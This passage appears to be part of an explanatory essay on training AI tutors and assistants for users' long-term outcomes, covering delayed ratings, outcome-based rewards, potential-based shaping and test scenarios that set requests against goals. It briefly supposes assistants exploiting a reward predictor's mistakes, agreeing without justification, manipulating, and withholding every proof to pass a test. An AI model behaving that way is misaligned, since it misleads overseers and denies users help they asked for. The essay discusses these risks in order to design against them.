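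The researchers trained some versions to make people's decisions more accurate and others to help people learn about the task, then tested them in experiments with 316 and 964 people. People supported by a version trained for accuracy made more accurate decisions than people with other kinds of support. The versions trained for learning only sometimes improved learning.

This shows that software can learn when to hold back, at least when it chooses from a few options in a fixed task. A chatbot has far more possible replies and gets far more kinds of request. The weaker results for people's learning are also a concern, since learning is the aim that matters most for unaided performance. Learning may be harder to train for because it shows up only in a person's later decisions, while the accuracy of a decision can be checked at once.

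The same method could apply to proofs. The software would use a record of the student's recent attempts to choose among a full proof, a hint, a question and silence. It would be rewarded if the student later solved similar problems alone. As in Noti and colleagues' model, the best choice for tonight's problem could differ from the best choice for the whole term.

### Ratings after the consequences

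Developers could keep using people's judgments but collect them later. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate assistants, and would train on them only after checking that they measure something real.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected such ratings and found that some of them change, but they did not train a model on the ratings. They got follow-up ratings for fewer than half of the conversations, even with software that prompted people. The missing answers could bias the result, for example if students who failed the exam ignored the survey.

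A later rating also has some of the limits of an immediate one. After the exam, the student knows their mark but not the mark they would have got with hints. A student who was given finished proofs all term and barely passed might credit the assistant with the pass.

Follow-ups also raise privacy concerns, since an assistant that asks how a break-up went is collecting sensitive information. Anderson and colleagues agree that developers should collect as little as possible and only from people who opt in. They argue that the usual alternatives, engagement and retention, also shape people's lives over the long term, without anyone checking how.

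### Rewards from later outcomes

A developer could instead reward the assistant for later results, such as a test score, rather than for people's opinions. This removes the guesswork about whether help worked, but it needs a lot of data. If 80% of students who get hints can later solve a similar problem alone, compared with 65% of those who get complete solutions, researchers would need about 135 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the rates were 68% and 65%, they would need about 3,900 per group.

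That is only to compare two general approaches. To train a model, the developer also has to work out which of the many replies in a term of tutoring affected the outcome. Engineers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal that could help, in order of increasing cost.

The easiest method is to score each reply for behaviour that research links to good outcomes. This might include helping someone tolerate uncertainty about a relationship, or leaving the next step of a proof to the student. These behaviours need checking against real outcomes, because even sensible-looking ones can fail. In Chen and Gero's experiment, for example, requiring a draft did not improve recall.

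The second is to train another model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and to reward each step by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the student starts with a 50% chance of solving next week's problem alone. A hint raises the prediction to 55%, working out the next line raises it to 70%, and explaining the whole argument raises it to 75%. These steps earn 5, 15 and 5 points. If the student then solves the problem, the final step earns the remaining 25 points, for a total of 50. If they fail, that step loses 75 points, for a total of −50.

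The total always equals the final result (100 or 0) minus the starting prediction of 50, which the assistant can't affect. So the assistant gets feedback along the way, but the behaviour with the highest average total is still the one with the best average outcome. This method, called *potential-based shaping*, works only if the developer eventually includes the real result. If the training uses predictions alone, the assistant may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

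The third signal, and the slowest to collect, comes from comparing students' whole histories with an assistant. Raters might compare a term in which the assistant gave one student hints with a term in which it gave another finished proofs, knowing how each student felt and performed at the end. Raters don't have to judge each reply, but the developer has to wait months for every comparison.

Anderson and colleagues have proposed these three signals but have not trained an assistant with them. Whichever signal developers used, they would still have to choose which outcome to aim for. A tutor rewarded only for exam marks might drill students on likely questions and leave them hating mathematics. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues would keep helpfulness, truthfulness, support and the user's agency as separate targets and set explicit limits on failures such as manipulation. Denton and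 colleagues add that other influences on people's lives make it hard to trace a later result to a model's behaviour. Randomly assigning students to different versions of the tutor would help with this, as it did in the school trials.

### Tests that set goals against requests

Developers could also test whether an assistant notices when a request conflicts with the user's own goal. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios for testing models against the written targets in its Model Spec. The set covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. Anderson and colleagues propose that developers test specifically for unjustified agreement, including over many conversations, and repeat the tests after each major update.

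For less responsive help, a useful test would present the same request in different circumstances:

- The student said last week that they want to learn to write proofs. A good reply mentions this and offers a first step.
- The student needs the result for a physics report. A good reply gives the proof, and a hint counts as a failure.
- The student gives no reason. A good reply might give the proof and offer to practise the method, or ask a short question.
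- The student has heard the case for a hint and still wants the proof. A good reply gives it without a lecture.

The second and fourth cases matter as much as the first. Without them, an assistant could score perfectly by withholding every proof, just as an assistant trained on immediate approval could do well by never withholding one. Raters would also need to judge each reply against the student's stated goal, because choosing the reply they liked best could bring back the preference the test is meant to check.

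Passing would show that an assistant can tell these students apart. Only a later test without the assistant can show whether the first student learns more from the offered step.
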